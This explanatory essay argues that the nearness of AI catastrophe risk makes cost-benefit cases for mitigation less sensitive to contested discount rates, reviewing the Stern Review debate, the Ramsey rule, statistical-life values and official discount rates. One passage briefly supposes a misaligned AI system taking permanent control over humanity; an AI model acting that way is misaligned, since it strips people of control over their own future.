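# Why near-term AI risk reduces reliance on contested discounting choices

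## The argument and the economics it uses

Economists use discounting to compare costs and benefits that arrive at different times. They reduce the value of a future benefit by a set percentage, called the discount rate, for each year of waiting. The size of this rate became a public controversy in late 2006, when the economist Nicholas Stern published a review for the British government that called for strong and early cuts in greenhouse gas emissions. The cuts would cost money immediately, while most of the damage they would prevent lay a century or more away. In *The "Stern Review" on the Economics of Climate Change*, the Yale economist William Nordhaus (2006) highlighted the average losses in one of the Review's more severe scenarios: less than 1% of world output in 2050, 2.9% in 2100 and 13.8% in 2200. Nordhaus and other critics argued that such distant losses could justify large sacrifices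 now only at an unusually low discount rate.

An AI catastrophe may come much sooner. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley cite a 2021 estimate by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith of a more than 10% risk that advanced AI permanently destroys humanity's prospects before 2070. Many people now alive can expect to live until then. If the people at risk are already alive, the case for protecting them resembles the case for safer roads or cleaner air, and a government might make it with the same tools. The argument has five steps, each followed in brackets by the section that tests it.

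1. The further off a benefit lies, the more its value today depends on the discount rate. ("Why the Stern Review's critics attacked its discount rate" and "What the discount rate does to a near catastrophe")
2. A substantial share of the risk of AI catastrophe falls within the next few decades. ("How soon and how likely: the estimates that replace the discount rate")
3. Governments already put a money value on preventing the deaths of living people. ("A cost-benefit test that counts only people now alive")
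4. Some mitigation, meaning spending or rules that lower the probability of a catastrophe, costs less than the value of the deaths it would prevent. ("How much a self-interested generation would spend" and, for mitigation by delay, "When precaution means delaying AI's benefits")
5. So ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies that mitigation, with no appeal to distant generations and no need to treat wellbeing as equally important whenever it occurs. ("What a test confined to living people leaves out")

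Any comparison of costs and benefits over time, including the one in step 4, uses some discount rate. Because the danger is near, the comparison should give the same result across the range of rates that governments use.

Step 5 could support the conclusion that governments should spend more than they do now on lowering the risk, or the stronger conclusion that discounting no longer matters once the danger is near. The evidence supports only the first. At 7% a year, a benefit ten years off still loses about half its value, so a project whose benefits only slightly exceed its costs before discounting can fail a cost-benefit test for that reason alone. The rate matters more when the harm comes late, or when mitigation means delaying AI and so postponing whatever good it would do.

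### Present value and the Ramsey rule

Someone who borrows £100 at 3% interest owes £103 a year later, so £103 due in a year is worth £100 now, which is called its present value. This example comes from *Debating Climate Economics* (Ackerman 2007), a report on the Stern controversy for the environmental group Friends of the Earth. *Discounting for climate change*, by Greaves, gives the present value of a benefit B that arrives after t years as B × e^(−rt), where r is the discount rate. The discount compounds, so over long periods small differences in r make large differences in present value. At Stern's rate of 1.4%, £1 million of damage a century away has a present value of about £247,000. At 6%, which the economist Martin Weitzman took to be the consensus among climate economists, its present value is about £2,500, or a hundredth as much.

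The standard way to choose r is the Ramsey rule, which bears the name of Frank Ramsey, the Cambridge mathematician and philosopher who wrote a founding paper on optimal saving in 1928:

r = δ + ηg

Here δ is pure time preference, the part of the discount rate that gives future wellbeing less weight only because it comes later, and g is the growth rate of consumption per person. The elasticity of marginal utility, η, measures how quickly an extra unit of consumption loses value as people grow richer. At η = 0, an extra pound does the same good for everyone, rich or poor. At η = 1, it does half as much good for a person who is twice as rich, and at η = 2, a quarter as much.

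Greaves derives the rule by imagining a planner who wants to maximize the sum of wellbeing over time, after any discount for lateness. The planner can give up some consumption today for one extra unit in t years. By then people will be richer by a factor of e^(gt), so if η is constant, an extra unit will do e^(−ηgt) times as much good as it would today. The planner also weights wellbeing at that date by e^(−δt). Multiplying the two factors gives e^(−(δ + ηg)t), so the exchange is worth making only if the investment returns more than δ + ηg a year.

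Stern expected consumption per person to grow by 1.3% a year and set η at 1 and δ at 0.1%, which gives r = 0.1% + 1 × 1.3% = 1.4%. The Green Book, the British Treasury's guide to appraising policies, used the same η but a δ of 1.5% and growth of 2%, which gives 3.5%.

Stern's 0.1% represents the chance each year that some disaster destroys humanity and leaves nobody to enjoy later benefits, rather than impatience. Ackerman calls the number arbitrary. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) presents a model in which all discounting comes from this risk and from individual deaths. This is awkward for the AI case, because anyone who sets δ this way and takes AI risk seriously has to raise it above Stern's figure, and a higher δ lowers the value of the later benefits that preventing a disaster now would secure. Carlsmith's 10%, spread evenly over 2021 to 2070, comes to about 0.2% a year from AI alone, although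 it includes outcomes that people would survive.

### Ethics and market returns

Economists who disagree about r may be disagreeing about ethics or about markets, and the ethical dispute concerns δ. Supporters of a zero δ argue from impartiality that curing a headache does as much good in one year as in another, if the person and the circumstances are the same. They add that a positive δ can favour an outcome that is worse for someone and better for nobody. Greaves gives the example of Sarah, who could live in this century or the next and would be slightly better off in the next, with no change for anyone else. A planner with a positive δ may prefer that she live in this one.

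Defenders of a positive δ answer that morality lets people favour their friends and family over strangers, and for the same reason lets them favour people close to them in time. They also object that impartiality between generations would demand too much sacrifice. Kenneth Arrow calculated that, under plausible-looking assumptions, people with a zero δ would have to save more than two-thirds of their income for descendants who will probably be richer than they are. Others think he got this result only because he chose too low an η or left out technical progress.

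The dispute over markets concerns r as a whole. Some economists would skip the ethics and set r equal to an observed rate of return. They argue from opportunity cost. If other investments return 5% a year, a project that returns 3% leaves the future with less than it could have had. Some also argue that interest rates reflect how citizens themselves trade present against future consumption, and that a democratic government should follow its citizens. Greaves replies that the opportunity cost argument addresses a different question. The Ramsey rule is a test of whether a project is better than consuming the money today. In a society that saves too little, a project can pass that test and still be worse than the best available investment.

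People who make the AI argument hope to avoid both disputes by using the discount rates that governments already use. Shulman and Thornley report that in the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency uses rates of 2% and 3%, and the White House office that reviews regulations instructs agencies to use 3% and 7%. The official rationale for these rates mixes opportunity cost with pure time preference, so an analyst can adopt them as a compromise between the two positions without having to defend either.

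### The value of a statistical life

Cost-benefit analysis compares a policy's costs and benefits in money, so assessing a safety measure requires a money value for lower risk. Governments use the value of a statistical life (VSL), which is the value of preventing one expected death. Economists infer it from what people pay for small reductions in their own risk. If 1,000 people each face a 1-in-1,000 risk of dying this year, and each would pay $10,000 to remove it, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average, so the VSL is $10 million. Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian minister, points out in the lecture *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury, 2026) that the VSL values small changes in risk and doesn't put a price on any particular person's life.

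Some researchers estimate the value of a statistical life by asking people what they would pay to reduce their risk of death. Others infer it from behaviour, such as spending on bicycle helmets and smoke alarms, or the extra wages workers receive for dangerous jobs. The US Department of Transportation's main estimate for 2021 was $11.8 million, within a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

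The method suits programmes that make a worldwide disaster slightly less likely, because they lower almost everyone's risk of death by a small amount, much as a guard rail does for the drivers on one road. It works less well when the change in risk is large, since few people could pay $10 million to escape certain death.

A programme can pass this test and still be a poor use of a donor's money. *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”*, an informal online post that states the argument, equates a one-in-a-million chance of preventing an apocalypse with saving 7,000 lives. It estimates that highly effective charities could save that many for $30 million, or about $4,300 a life, which is less than a two-thousandth of the VSL in the example above. Another post, *prioritizing x risks may require caring about future people*, questions whether one can rank existential risks above other causes without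 giving weight to future generations. Both posts are about how to rank good causes. A government cost-benefit test is easier to pass because a policy's benefits only have to exceed its costs, and step 4 of the argument requires no more than that.

### Future people and two kinds of catastrophe

Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future, including whether future people exist at all, carry great or overriding moral weight. According to *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), many longtermists regard AI as the leading source of existential risk this century. Shulman and Thornley see two problems with basing government policy on the longtermist case. First, many people reject its premise that it would be an overwhelming loss if future generations never existed. Second, those who accept the premise can use it to justify too much. For example, they could justify sacrificing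 pensions and medical care to build sealed underground colonies, where residents train to rebuild civilisation, for tiny reductions in risk.

A person-affecting view has neither problem. On this view, an outcome is better or worse only if it is better or worse for particular people, here those already alive. Extinction is then terrible because it kills everyone now living, but people who never come to exist lose nothing. On the total view, each additional happy life also counts as a gain. In the AI argument, the person-affecting count is a minimum, which a longtermist can also accept because including future lives makes prevention worth more if those lives would be good. According to Leigh, the economist Charles Jones finds that large spending on AI risk pays for itself even when only people now alive are counted, so nobody needs "heroic ethical assumptions" to take extinction seriously.

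Once future lives do count, the choice of rate matters a great deal again. In an Australian Treasury lecture, Leigh calculates that at 5% a year, the life of Christopher Columbus would be worth more than those of all 8 billion people alive today. Yet whether future people's existence has value is a separate question from how large δ should be. Greaves notes that standard discounting models take the size of the future population as given. Economists can use them to compare richer and poorer futures, but not to judge how bad it would be if the people in those futures never lived. Economists could therefore settle Stern's dispute with his critics over δ without resolving any of the disagreement between longtermists and their opponents.

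The calculations also depend on what counts as a catastrophe. Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or another permanent destruction of humanity's long-term prospects. A nuclear war that killed 5 billion people would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one if the survivors eventually rebuilt, even after thousands of years. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates that over the next 100 years the chance of full-scale nuclear war is about 5%, but the existential risk from nuclear war is about 1 in 1,000.

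*The Paradox of Doom* notes that a misaligned AI system, one whose goals conflict with human intentions, might take control permanently and leave people alive. That would be an existential catastrophe, but an analyst who multiplies expected deaths by the value of a statistical life would miss it. Published estimates of AI risk often combine this outcome with extinction. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, the median respondent gave a 5% probability to extinction or permanent and severe disempowerment. Shulman and Thornley use Ord's 10% estimate of existential risk from AI over the next century in their calculation as though every such catastrophe would kill at least 5 billion people.

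## Why the Stern Review's critics attacked its discount rate

Stern's team estimated that unchecked climate change would do as much harm as losing at least 5% of world consumption every year, "now and forever", and perhaps as much as 20%. Avoiding most of that harm would cost about 1% of output a year. Earlier economic studies had mostly recommended modest cuts in emissions at first and much deeper ones later, once societies were richer, which Nordhaus calls the climate-policy ramp. Stern used similar data and the same kind of model but reached a very different answer, and most critics attributed the difference to the discount rate.

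Critics mainly disputed two of the numbers behind Stern's 1.4% discount rate, the δ of 0.1% and the η of 1. The annex to the Review's second chapter allows a positive δ only for the "exogenous possibility of extinction", meaning extinction from causes outside the policy under study, such as an asteroid. *Reflections on the Stern Review (1)* (Dietz, Hope and colleagues, 2007), a reply to the critics by Stern and three co-authors, notes that 0.1% a year implies roughly a one-in-ten chance that humanity does not survive the century. It accepts that a pessimist would choose a higher number. The astronomer Martin Rees gave even odds of surviving the century, which implies a δ of 0.7%. The reply calls an η of 1 "fairly standard", but this choice proved harder to defend than the δ.

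### How distant losses became a loss "now and forever"

In the severe scenario Nordhaus picked out, average losses do not reach 13.8% of output until 2200. Yet the Review summarizes the same scenario as a loss of 14.4% "now and forever".

Sterner and Persson, in *An Even Sterner Review*, explain how Stern's team calculated this figure. The team began with the path that consumption would follow under climate change, which falls further and further behind the path without it. They then looked for another path that grows at the undamaged rate throughout but yields the same total wellbeing after discounting. To match that total, the new path has to start below the path without climate change and stay below it by a constant percentage. This percentage is the loss "now and forever". Nobody expected consumption to drop by 14.4% in 2006, and Nordhaus read the Review as estimating no actual loss that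 year.

Because Stern set η at 1, the calculation is easy to approximate by hand. At η = 1, losing a tenth of one's consumption does as much harm to a rich person as to a poor one, so growth doesn't change how much a percentage loss counts, and the weight of each date depends only on δ. The loss "now and forever" is roughly the average of the percentage losses at all future dates, with weights that shrink at a rate of δ per year.

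At a δ of 0.1%, 82% of the total weight (e^(−0.001 × 200)) falls after the first two centuries. Nordhaus puts the average loss during those two centuries at around 5%. If losses then stay at 13.8%, the weighted average is 0.18 × 5% + 0.82 × 13.8%, or about 12%. The Review's figure is higher still, partly because its model gives extra weight to unusually bad outcomes and includes a growing population, which adds weight to later losses.

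At a δ of 3%, 95% of the weight would fall in the first century, when losses reach only 2.9%. Nordhaus calculated that more than half of the Review's damage "now and forever" occurs after 2800 (journal version of his critique, quoted in Michl 2008, *Discounting Nordhaus*).

### Nordhaus's three runs

To measure the effect of discounting, Nordhaus used DICE, his model of the world economy and the climate. DICE finds the path of investment and emission cuts that maximizes discounted wellbeing, and the carbon price along that path. At that price, the cost of avoiding one more ton of emissions equals the damage the ton would do. Nordhaus ran the model three times, changing only δ and η. The table adds the discount rate that the Ramsey rule gives for each run if consumption per person grows by 2% a year, a round number Nordhaus uses for illustration.

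| Assumptions | δ | η | r at 2% growth | Carbon price in 2005, per ton of carbon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus's own | 3%, falling to about 1% over 300 years | 1 | 5% at first | $17.12 |
| Stern's δ | 0.1% | 1 | 2.1% | $159 |
| Stern's δ, with η raised to fit market data | 0.1% | 2.25 | 4.6% | $19.55 |

Under Nordhaus's assumptions, the best policy cuts emissions by 6% in 2005 and 14% in 2050. With Stern's pure time discount rate (δ), it cuts them by half as early as 2015, and the cuts then increase less steeply.

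For the last run, Nordhaus kept δ at 0.1% but raised η until the model matched actual growth, saving and returns on capital. The carbon price fell almost to its usual level in his model. This complicates his claim that Stern's recommendations depend decisively on a near-zero "social discount rate", a term he uses for δ, because the carbon price depended on r as a whole. A planner who gives every generation's wellbeing equal weight may still recommend the climate-policy ramp if they expect later generations to be much richer and think extra consumption does rich people little good.

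Nordhaus also tried to show that Stern's assumptions lead to absurd advice. He imagined scientists discovering a "wrinkle" in the climate system that will cost 0.01% of output every year from 2200 onward. According to Nordhaus, Stern's method would justify paying 15% of a year's world consumption today, about $7 trillion, to remove it. With the same weights as before and η = 1, permanently losing a fraction x of consumption, starting in 200 years, is equivalent to losing about x × e^(−200δ) ÷ δ of one year's consumption today. Dividing by a δ of 0.1% multiplies the yearly loss by 1,000.

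With a constant population, this formula gives about 8% rather than 15%, so the working paper's figure must rest on some further assumption or be too high. The 2007 journal version uses a loss of 0.1% and a payment of 56% of a year's consumption, which follows from the formula if each further cut in consumption hurts more than the last. In both versions, the payment is very large and the loss is too small to notice.

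Nordhaus calculates that if the wrinkle had only a 10% chance of being real, Stern's assumptions would justify a premium of almost 2% of current income to remove the risk of a loss beginning in 2200, and nearly as much if the loss began in 2400. At conventional discount rates, the premium for the 2200 loss would be 0.0002%. Nordhaus calls this a hair trigger, because a small revision to a guess about the distant future would hugely change how much people should spend today. He also worried about the same reasoning being used outside climate policy, and imagined governments starting wars over speculative technologies three centuries away.

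### Weitzman's and Dasgupta's objections

Weitzman (2007), in *A Review of The Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, reduced the dispute to a single exchange. A government can give up 1% of output now to prevent a loss of 5% of output a century later. Output will have grown by then, so the later 5% is a larger sum of money, but the government also discounts it. The ratio of benefit to cost is

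5 × e^(100(g − r))

With Stern's numbers, r exceeds g by only 0.1 percentage points, and the ratio is 4.5. Weitzman set δ at 2%, η at 2 and growth at 2%, which gives an r of 6%. The ratio then falls to about one tenth, and the project clearly fails. Weitzman points out that a δ of zero with an η of 3 also gives 6%, so this comparison, like Nordhaus's last run, is about r rather than δ.

The result depends as much on the hundred-year delay as on the discount rate. At Weitzman's 6%, the same exchange would break even if the damage were about 40 years away, and it would be worthwhile if the damage came sooner. His objection to Stern therefore applies only weakly to a policy that prevents equally large losses within a few decades.

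Weitzman, as quoted by Ackerman, concluded that Stern "may be right for the wrong reasons". He argued that economists know less about the right long-run discount rate than they usually admit, and that standard models leave out the most important reason to act, a small chance of ruinous warming. If that happened, growth would be low or negative, people would be poor, and each extra unit of consumption would be worth a great deal to them. Spending on emission cuts would therefore be more like buying insurance than moving consumption from one generation to a richer one.

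The Cambridge economist Partha Dasgupta objected instead to the Review's η of 1. In *Accounting for well-being* (2006), he agrees that nobody's wellbeing should count for less because of when they live, and has "little problem" with a δ of 0.1%. But he argues that an η of 1 reflects too little concern for inequality, because it implies that people today should make large sacrifices for descendants who will probably be much better off.

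Dasgupta's main evidence is the saving rate that the Review's values of δ and η would imply. Take an economy without risk in which investment returns 4% a year. If δ is 0.1% and η is 1, the Ramsey rule says that consumption should grow by 4% − 0.1% = 3.9% a year. If all growth has to come from reinvested income, people must reinvest 3.9/4 of their income, or 97.5%. Britain was saving about 15%. Dasgupta took the 97.5% as proof that the parameters were wrong. With an η of 3, the same economy would need a saving rate of only 32.5%.

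A higher η can also strengthen the case for cutting emissions. It lowers the value of helping rich descendants, but it gives more weight to futures in which warming has left people poor. Dasgupta says which effect is larger depends on whether the worst risks of warming outweigh expected growth, and he criticizes the Review for not testing how its conclusions change with η.

### Was the discount rate the main target?

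Critics had other complaints. Nordhaus thought Stern had favoured studies with high and sometimes speculative damage estimates. Weitzman thought Stern had understated the cost of cutting emissions, and others thought he had underrated people's ability to adapt to a warmer world. Ackerman sorts the criticisms into three groups: the discount rate, the treatment of risk, and the way Stern counted costs and benefits.

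Nordhaus, Weitzman and Dasgupta nevertheless all centred their criticism on discounting or the values behind it, and good evidence supports this focus. In DICE, switching to Stern's δ multiplied the carbon price by about nine. The Review's own figure, $311, was about twice the resulting price, and Nordhaus could not identify the source of the remaining gap because the two models differ. Dasgupta points out that the economist William Cline used almost the same δ and η as Stern in 1992, long before the newer climate science in the Review, and also found that aggressive cuts were worthwhile, with benefits about 1.3 times the costs.

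The disputes are hard to separate, though, because a low discount rate makes every disagreement about the distant future matter more. Nordhaus gave Dasgupta an early set of DICE results in which Stern's δ produced a carbon price of about $150. A slightly more pessimistic worst case raised the price to $400, more than the Review's own figure. The same change would have mattered much less at a high discount rate, because most of the extra damage comes late.

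### The ethical reply

Dietz and colleagues describe any δ above the allowance for extinction as discrimination by date of birth. At a δ of 2%, someone born in 2008 counts for about half as much as someone born in 1973, even if the two are equally rich. They argue that although people may well prefer to have benefits sooner in their own lives, this is no reason to give other people less weight for being born later.

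They also deny that markets reveal the right rate. People trading in markets don't decide together how their generation should share resources with the next one. Market rates also vary widely. British investors, for example, had recently bought 50-year government bonds that paid 0.4% a year above inflation. Returns on private capital may also overstate what society gains, since they leave out the damage the investments do to the climate.

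Nordhaus answers this in passages that Michl quotes. He accuses Stern of taking "the lofty vantage point of the world social planner" and says that his own baseline only describes how markets and policies currently work. He compares himself to a marine biologist, who can describe what sea creatures eat without approving of it.

Michl objects that this description favours one group of people. In the models he uses, workers save for retirement and leave nothing to their children, while owners of capital pass wealth on, so the long-run link between growth and the return on capital depends only on how the owners save. An economist who infers δ from market returns is in effect giving the planner the owners' preferences. This conclusion depends on a stark division between classes, but it shows that a market return need not measure what citizens in general want for the future. Sterner and Persson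 make the simpler point against Nordhaus's method that economists use δ and η to make an ethical judgement, and that no judgement would be left to make if market data settled both numbers.

Stern's side had a strong technical reply to Dasgupta. The economist Brad DeLong showed that the absurd saving rate comes from leaving out technical progress. If new technology makes people richer anyway, they can save far less and still reach the growth the Ramsey rule calls for, so Stern's parameters imply believable saving rates.

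Dietz and colleagues also asked whether Dasgupta would accept what a higher η implies for inequality today. If one person has five times the resources of another and η is 2, an extra unit is worth 25 times as much to the poorer person. A government could then waste 95% of a transfer from the richer person to the poorer one and still do good. Sterner and Persson find it ironic that critics called Stern's η too low. Most cost-benefit studies count a dollar equally whoever receives it, which amounts to an η of zero. Economists who use a high η only when comparing generations apply concern for the poor in the one case where it benefits people alive today.

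### Would the case survive a higher rate?

Dietz and colleagues acknowledge that the ethical arguments could not settle the matter, so they also tested how much their results depended on each assumption. In their central case, climate change costs the equivalent of about 11% of consumption, now and forever. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Change in assumption | Effect on the 11% loss, in percentage points |
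|---|---|
| δ raised from 0.1% to 1.5% | −7.8 |
| η raised from 1 to 2 | −7.5 |
| Most likely values used in place of the full range of outcomes | −7.6 |
| No risk of abrupt climate catastrophe | −2.9 |
| Poor regions become as resilient as the European Union in 2100 | −1.5 |
| Warming feeds on itself more strongly | +3.6 |
| Damage rises with the cube of temperature | +23.3 |

Raising either δ or η removes about 70% of the loss. The remaining 3% or so still exceeds the 1% cost of Stern's policy. Ignoring unlikely but severe outcomes has about the same effect as raising δ to 1.5%, which supports Weitzman's view that the treatment of risk matters as much as discounting.

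The largest change comes from the assumption about how fast damage rises with temperature. In the central case, the most likely value of the exponent is 1.3, so doubling the warming multiplies the damage by about 2.5. With an exponent of 3, doubling the warming multiplies the damage by 8.

These tests do not address Nordhaus's and Weitzman's objections, because the discount rates tested are well below the ones they defend. With growth of 1.3%, a δ of 1.5% gives an r of 2.8%, and an η of 2 gives 2.7%. The critics wanted 5% or 6%. Dietz and colleagues reply in part that no one should decide the question using a single economic model. Their main argument is based on the physical effects of warming on water, food, health and coastlines, and they think most people would willingly pay 1% of output to avoid the worst of them. That may be true, but it does not show that the policy passes a formal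 test at the critics' rates.

Ackerman reports that Kenneth Arrow tested Stern's policy in 2007 using the Review's severe climate scenario and an η of 2. Arrow found that the policy's benefits exceed its costs at any δ below 8.5%. No economist in the debate had proposed a δ anywhere near that high. On the face of it, this makes the argument about discounting irrelevant.

The result depends heavily on when the damage arrives. A threshold close to Arrow's follows from assuming that climate change immediately slows growth from 1.3% to 1.2% a year, and that the policy prevents this at a cost of 1% of consumption. That slowdown would leave people about 5% poorer after 50 years and about 10% poorer after a century, which are much larger losses than the Review projects at those dates. Much of the benefit of preventing it would come early enough to remain largely intact even at a high discount rate,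 whereas most of the benefit in the Review's projections comes too late for that. Arrow's threshold is therefore weak evidence that Stern's policy could be justified at a high discount rate, but it illustrates why preventing early harms is easier to justify than preventing late ones.

Sterner and Persson found another way to defend strong emissions cuts even with a high discount rate. Standard climate models assume that more consumer goods can make up for any environmental loss, dollar for dollar. But if phones become plentiful while clean water becomes scarce, water will become more valuable relative to phones. As an example, Sterner and Persson note that people in rich countries are far richer than they were a century or two ago, but no more of them employ maids, because maids' wages have risen at least as fast as average incomes.

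If environmental goods become more expensive relative to ordinary goods, an economist who values future environmental damage at today's prices will underestimate it. How fast their relative price rises depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily people replace one good with another as prices change. Sterner and Persson set it at 0.5, which means that ordinary goods are poor substitutes for environmental goods. If consumption of ordinary goods then grows by 2% a year and the supply of environmental goods stays constant, the relative price of environmental goods rises by 2% ÷ 0.5, or 4% a year. At a discount rate of 5%, the value today of a fixed amount of environmental damage falls by only about 1% for each year of delay.

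They built this effect into DICE and kept Nordhaus's high δ. They assumed that people get a tenth of their wellbeing from environmental goods, and that 2.5°C of warming harms these goods as much as it harms ordinary consumption. Without the price effect, carbon dioxide in the atmosphere passes 600 parts per million by 2100 and warming eventually exceeds 3.5°C. With it, the best policy holds carbon dioxide to about 450 parts per million in 2100 and warming to slightly over 2°C, similar to the results with Stern's δ. Emissions cuts start smaller than Stern's and later become deeper.

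This result depends heavily on the elasticity of substitution. When Sterner and Persson raised it to 1, the effect almost disappeared and emissions returned to roughly Nordhaus's path. They admit that nobody has a good estimate of this number for environmental goods as a whole. They chose a low one because the goods that are hardest to replace, such as clean water or pollination, come to dominate the total as they grow scarce. Strong climate action could therefore be defended without a low discount rate, but the alternatives also needed contested assumptions, about substitution or about the chance of disaster.

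Advocates of climate action therefore also had arguments that did not depend on Stern's ethics. A near-term catastrophe, such as one caused by AI, differs in that its cost keeps most of its value when discounted at ordinary rates, even without assuming that prices rise.

### What experts now recommend

Weitzman offered his 6% as a rough guess at what most economists would accept and did not defend it with evidence. Later surveys suggest that it was much too high. *Discounting Disentangled* (Drupp et al., 2018) surveyed more than 200 experts on which long-term rate governments should use for benefits that carry no risk. The median answer was 2%, and more than three-quarters of the experts found that figure acceptable. Most of them did not simply apply the Ramsey rule, so their agreement on the rate hides continuing disagreement about how to arrive at it.

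The same team, led by Frikk Nesje, later surveyed philosophers and published the results in *Philosophers and Economists Agree on Climate Policy Paths but for Different Reasons* (2023). The two groups' recommendations support similar climate policies, though their reasoning differs.

The benefits of climate policy are uncertain, so a risk-free rate may not be the right one for it. But the risk-free rate of 2% is far closer to Stern's 1.4% than to Weitzman's 6%. At 2%, with Stern's growth forecast, giving up 1% of output now to prevent a 5% loss in a century returns about 2.5 times its cost.

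## What the discount rate does to a near catastrophe

Stern and his critics were arguing about damage a century or more away. Over that long, a difference of a few percentage points in the discount rate can change a policy's value a hundredfold, but over ten years it matters far less. The table gives the present value of $1 million at Stern's 1.4% and at 3% and 7%, the two rates that American agencies use to judge regulations. Each figure is $1 million ÷ (1 + r)^t, because governments usually compound once a year. Greaves uses a continuous formula, which gives slightly different results.

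| Years until the benefit arrives | At 1.4% | At 3% | At 7% | Value at 1.4% ÷ value at 7% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $870,000 | $744,000 | $508,000 | 1.7 |
| 50 | $499,000 | $228,000 | $33,900 | 15 |
| 100 | $249,000 | $52,000 | $1,150 | 216 |
| 200 | $62,000 | $2,710 | $1.33 | 47,000 |

The ratio in the last column doubles about every 13 years. At ten years, moving from Stern's rate to 7% cuts the benefit by about two-fifths. Other numbers in the calculation are less certain. The highest value of a statistical life in the US Department of Transportation's range is 2.4 times the lowest. Shulman and Thornley cautiously assume that their proposed safety programme would lower the risk of global catastrophe over a decade by 0.1 percentage points, but their best estimate is 0.5, five times as much.

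They value the American lives saved by an immediate 0.1-point reduction at $1.27 trillion. They then assume that the reduction comes only at the end of the decade and discount at the official 7% rate, which leaves $646 billion. At the official 3% rate the same benefit would be worth about $945 billion, and at Stern's rate about $1.1 trillion. The assumed delay is deliberately harsh. If the benefit arrived evenly over the ten years, the 7% rate would leave about $920 billion.

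The choice of discount rate matters more the later a catastrophe would happen. Preventing one 20 years away is worth about 3 times as much at the lower rate as at 7%, and the ratio rises to about 5 at 30 years. Carlsmith's estimate of AI risk runs to 2070, 44 years after 2026, by which time the ratio is 11. A catastrophe in 2070 would still kill many people now alive, but at 7% preventing it would be worth only about a twentieth of its undiscounted value. The claim that nearness makes the discount rate unimportant is therefore much stronger for the next ten or twenty years than for "our lifetimes".

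### Official rates in late 2026

Since 2003, the White House's Office of Management and Budget had instructed American agencies to use discount rates of 3% and 7% in Circular A-4, its guide to regulatory analysis. In November 2023 the office issued a new version with a default rate of 2%, which applied to newly proposed rules from March 2024, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. An executive order of 31 January 2025, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (White House, 2025), instructed the office to revoke the new version and reinstate the old one. Cordes (2026), in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*, confirms that the 2003 version is back.

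Raising the discount rate from 2% to 7% cuts the present value of a benefit ten years away by 38% and that of a benefit a century away by more than 99%.

Cordes, an economist who reviewed the 2023 draft for the government, thought its proposed default of 1.7% was too precise and probably too low, because it drew on years when central banks were deliberately holding interest rates down. But Cordes also saw a case for going below 7%, and suggested a default of about 3%, with 2% and either 4% or 5% as alternatives. At any of those rates, a benefit ten years away keeps at least 61% of its value.

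The high rate is in daily use. The January 2025 order also requires agencies to offset the cost of new rules by repealing old ones. *Accounting Methods under EO 14192*, from the White House's regulatory review office (OIRA), converts every amount to 2024 terms at 7% a year, so a continuing cost of $200 million that begins in 2027 is recorded as $163 million.

A third set of federal rates is much lower. *2026 Discount Rates for OMB Circular No. A-94* (Vought, 2026) sets them at 1.6% after inflation for ten-year projects and 2.0% for thirty-year ones, based on the government's forecast of its borrowing costs. Agencies may use these rates to compare leasing with buying, or to find the cheapest way to reach a fixed goal, but not to decide whether a regulation is worth having. An agency could therefore discount at 1.6% when choosing between two equally effective ways to test AI systems, but would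 have to use 3% and 7% when deciding whether to require the tests.

Britain has moved in the other direction. In the 2026 Budget the chancellor, John Healey, lowered the headline Green Book rate to 3%. The rate had been 3.5% since 2003, with lower rates of 3.0% for years 31 to 75 and 2.5% after that (HM Treasury). The cut followed an independent review, and the University of York (2026) reports that ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and another five in part.

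*Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026) builds the 3% from a risk-free rate of 2% and a premium of 1%. The premium is included because most public projects pay off best when the economy is doing well, which is when people need extra money least. Freeman and Groom also recommend lower rates for later years. Under their full schedule, a benefit ten years away is worth 5% more than under the old one, and a benefit a century away is worth 53% more.

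Freeman and Groom recommend a discount rate of only 1.5% for what they call social insurance, meaning projects that guard society against severe disasters. Their examples are pandemic preparedness and measures against the largest terrorist attacks. Such projects do most of their good in terrible years, when people are poorer and each pound matters more. A benefit ten years away keeps 86% of its value at 1.5%, compared with 74% at 3%.

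AI safety work only partly fits the case for the lower rate, which is that the benefits arrive when people are poor. Systems capable of causing an AI disaster could also make people rich, so the disaster might come during a boom. A successful safety programme would then benefit a wealthy society. Freeman and Groom would also require each project's proponents to persuade the Treasury that it deserves the exception, so 3% is the safer rate to assume for a British calculation.

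### When the catastrophe happens and how long the loss lasts

The table of present values shows a catastrophe as a single loss on a single date. If extinction happened next year, the loss would begin almost at once, but it would also include everything that people would otherwise have enjoyed in every later year.

Andrew Leigh's lecture on human extinction, which the Australian Treasury published, expresses this with a standard formula for the wellbeing of a society over time:

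W = E ∫ e^(−δt) × u(c_t) × S_t dt

Here u(c_t) is people's wellbeing from consumption at time t, and S_t equals 1 while humanity survives and 0 afterwards. The integral adds up wellbeing over all future time, and E averages the result over possible futures. In a war or a depression, c_t falls and later recovers, but extinction sets S_t to 0 permanently, which removes all later wellbeing from the integral.

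To separate when the loss begins from how long it lasts, suppose that extinction would happen immediately and that survival is worth one unit of wellbeing a year. The table shows the total loss counted over 40 years and counted forever.

| Yearly discount | Loss over 40 years | Loss forever |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 39 | 1,000 |
| 1.4% | 30 | 71 |
| 3% | 23 | 33 |
| 7% | 13 | 14 |

The discounted value of an endless loss is 1 divided by the rate, so Stern's δ of 0.1% gives 1,000. At 7%, the first 40 years account for 93% of the total discounted value, so including later years makes little difference. At 0.1%, those 40 years account for only 4%. The totals under the two rates differ by a factor of 3 over the next 40 years and by a factor of 70 over all time, although the catastrophe happens on the same day in both cases.

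A count limited to people now alive should cover roughly forty years. Shulman and Thornley estimate that if a catastrophe killed every American in 2033, they would lose about 14.6 billion years of life, or a little over 40 years each. Most of those years would be lost by people already alive. For a catastrophe in 2035, Shulman and Thornley calculate that Americans alive in 2025 would gain about 80% of the years saved by preventing it.

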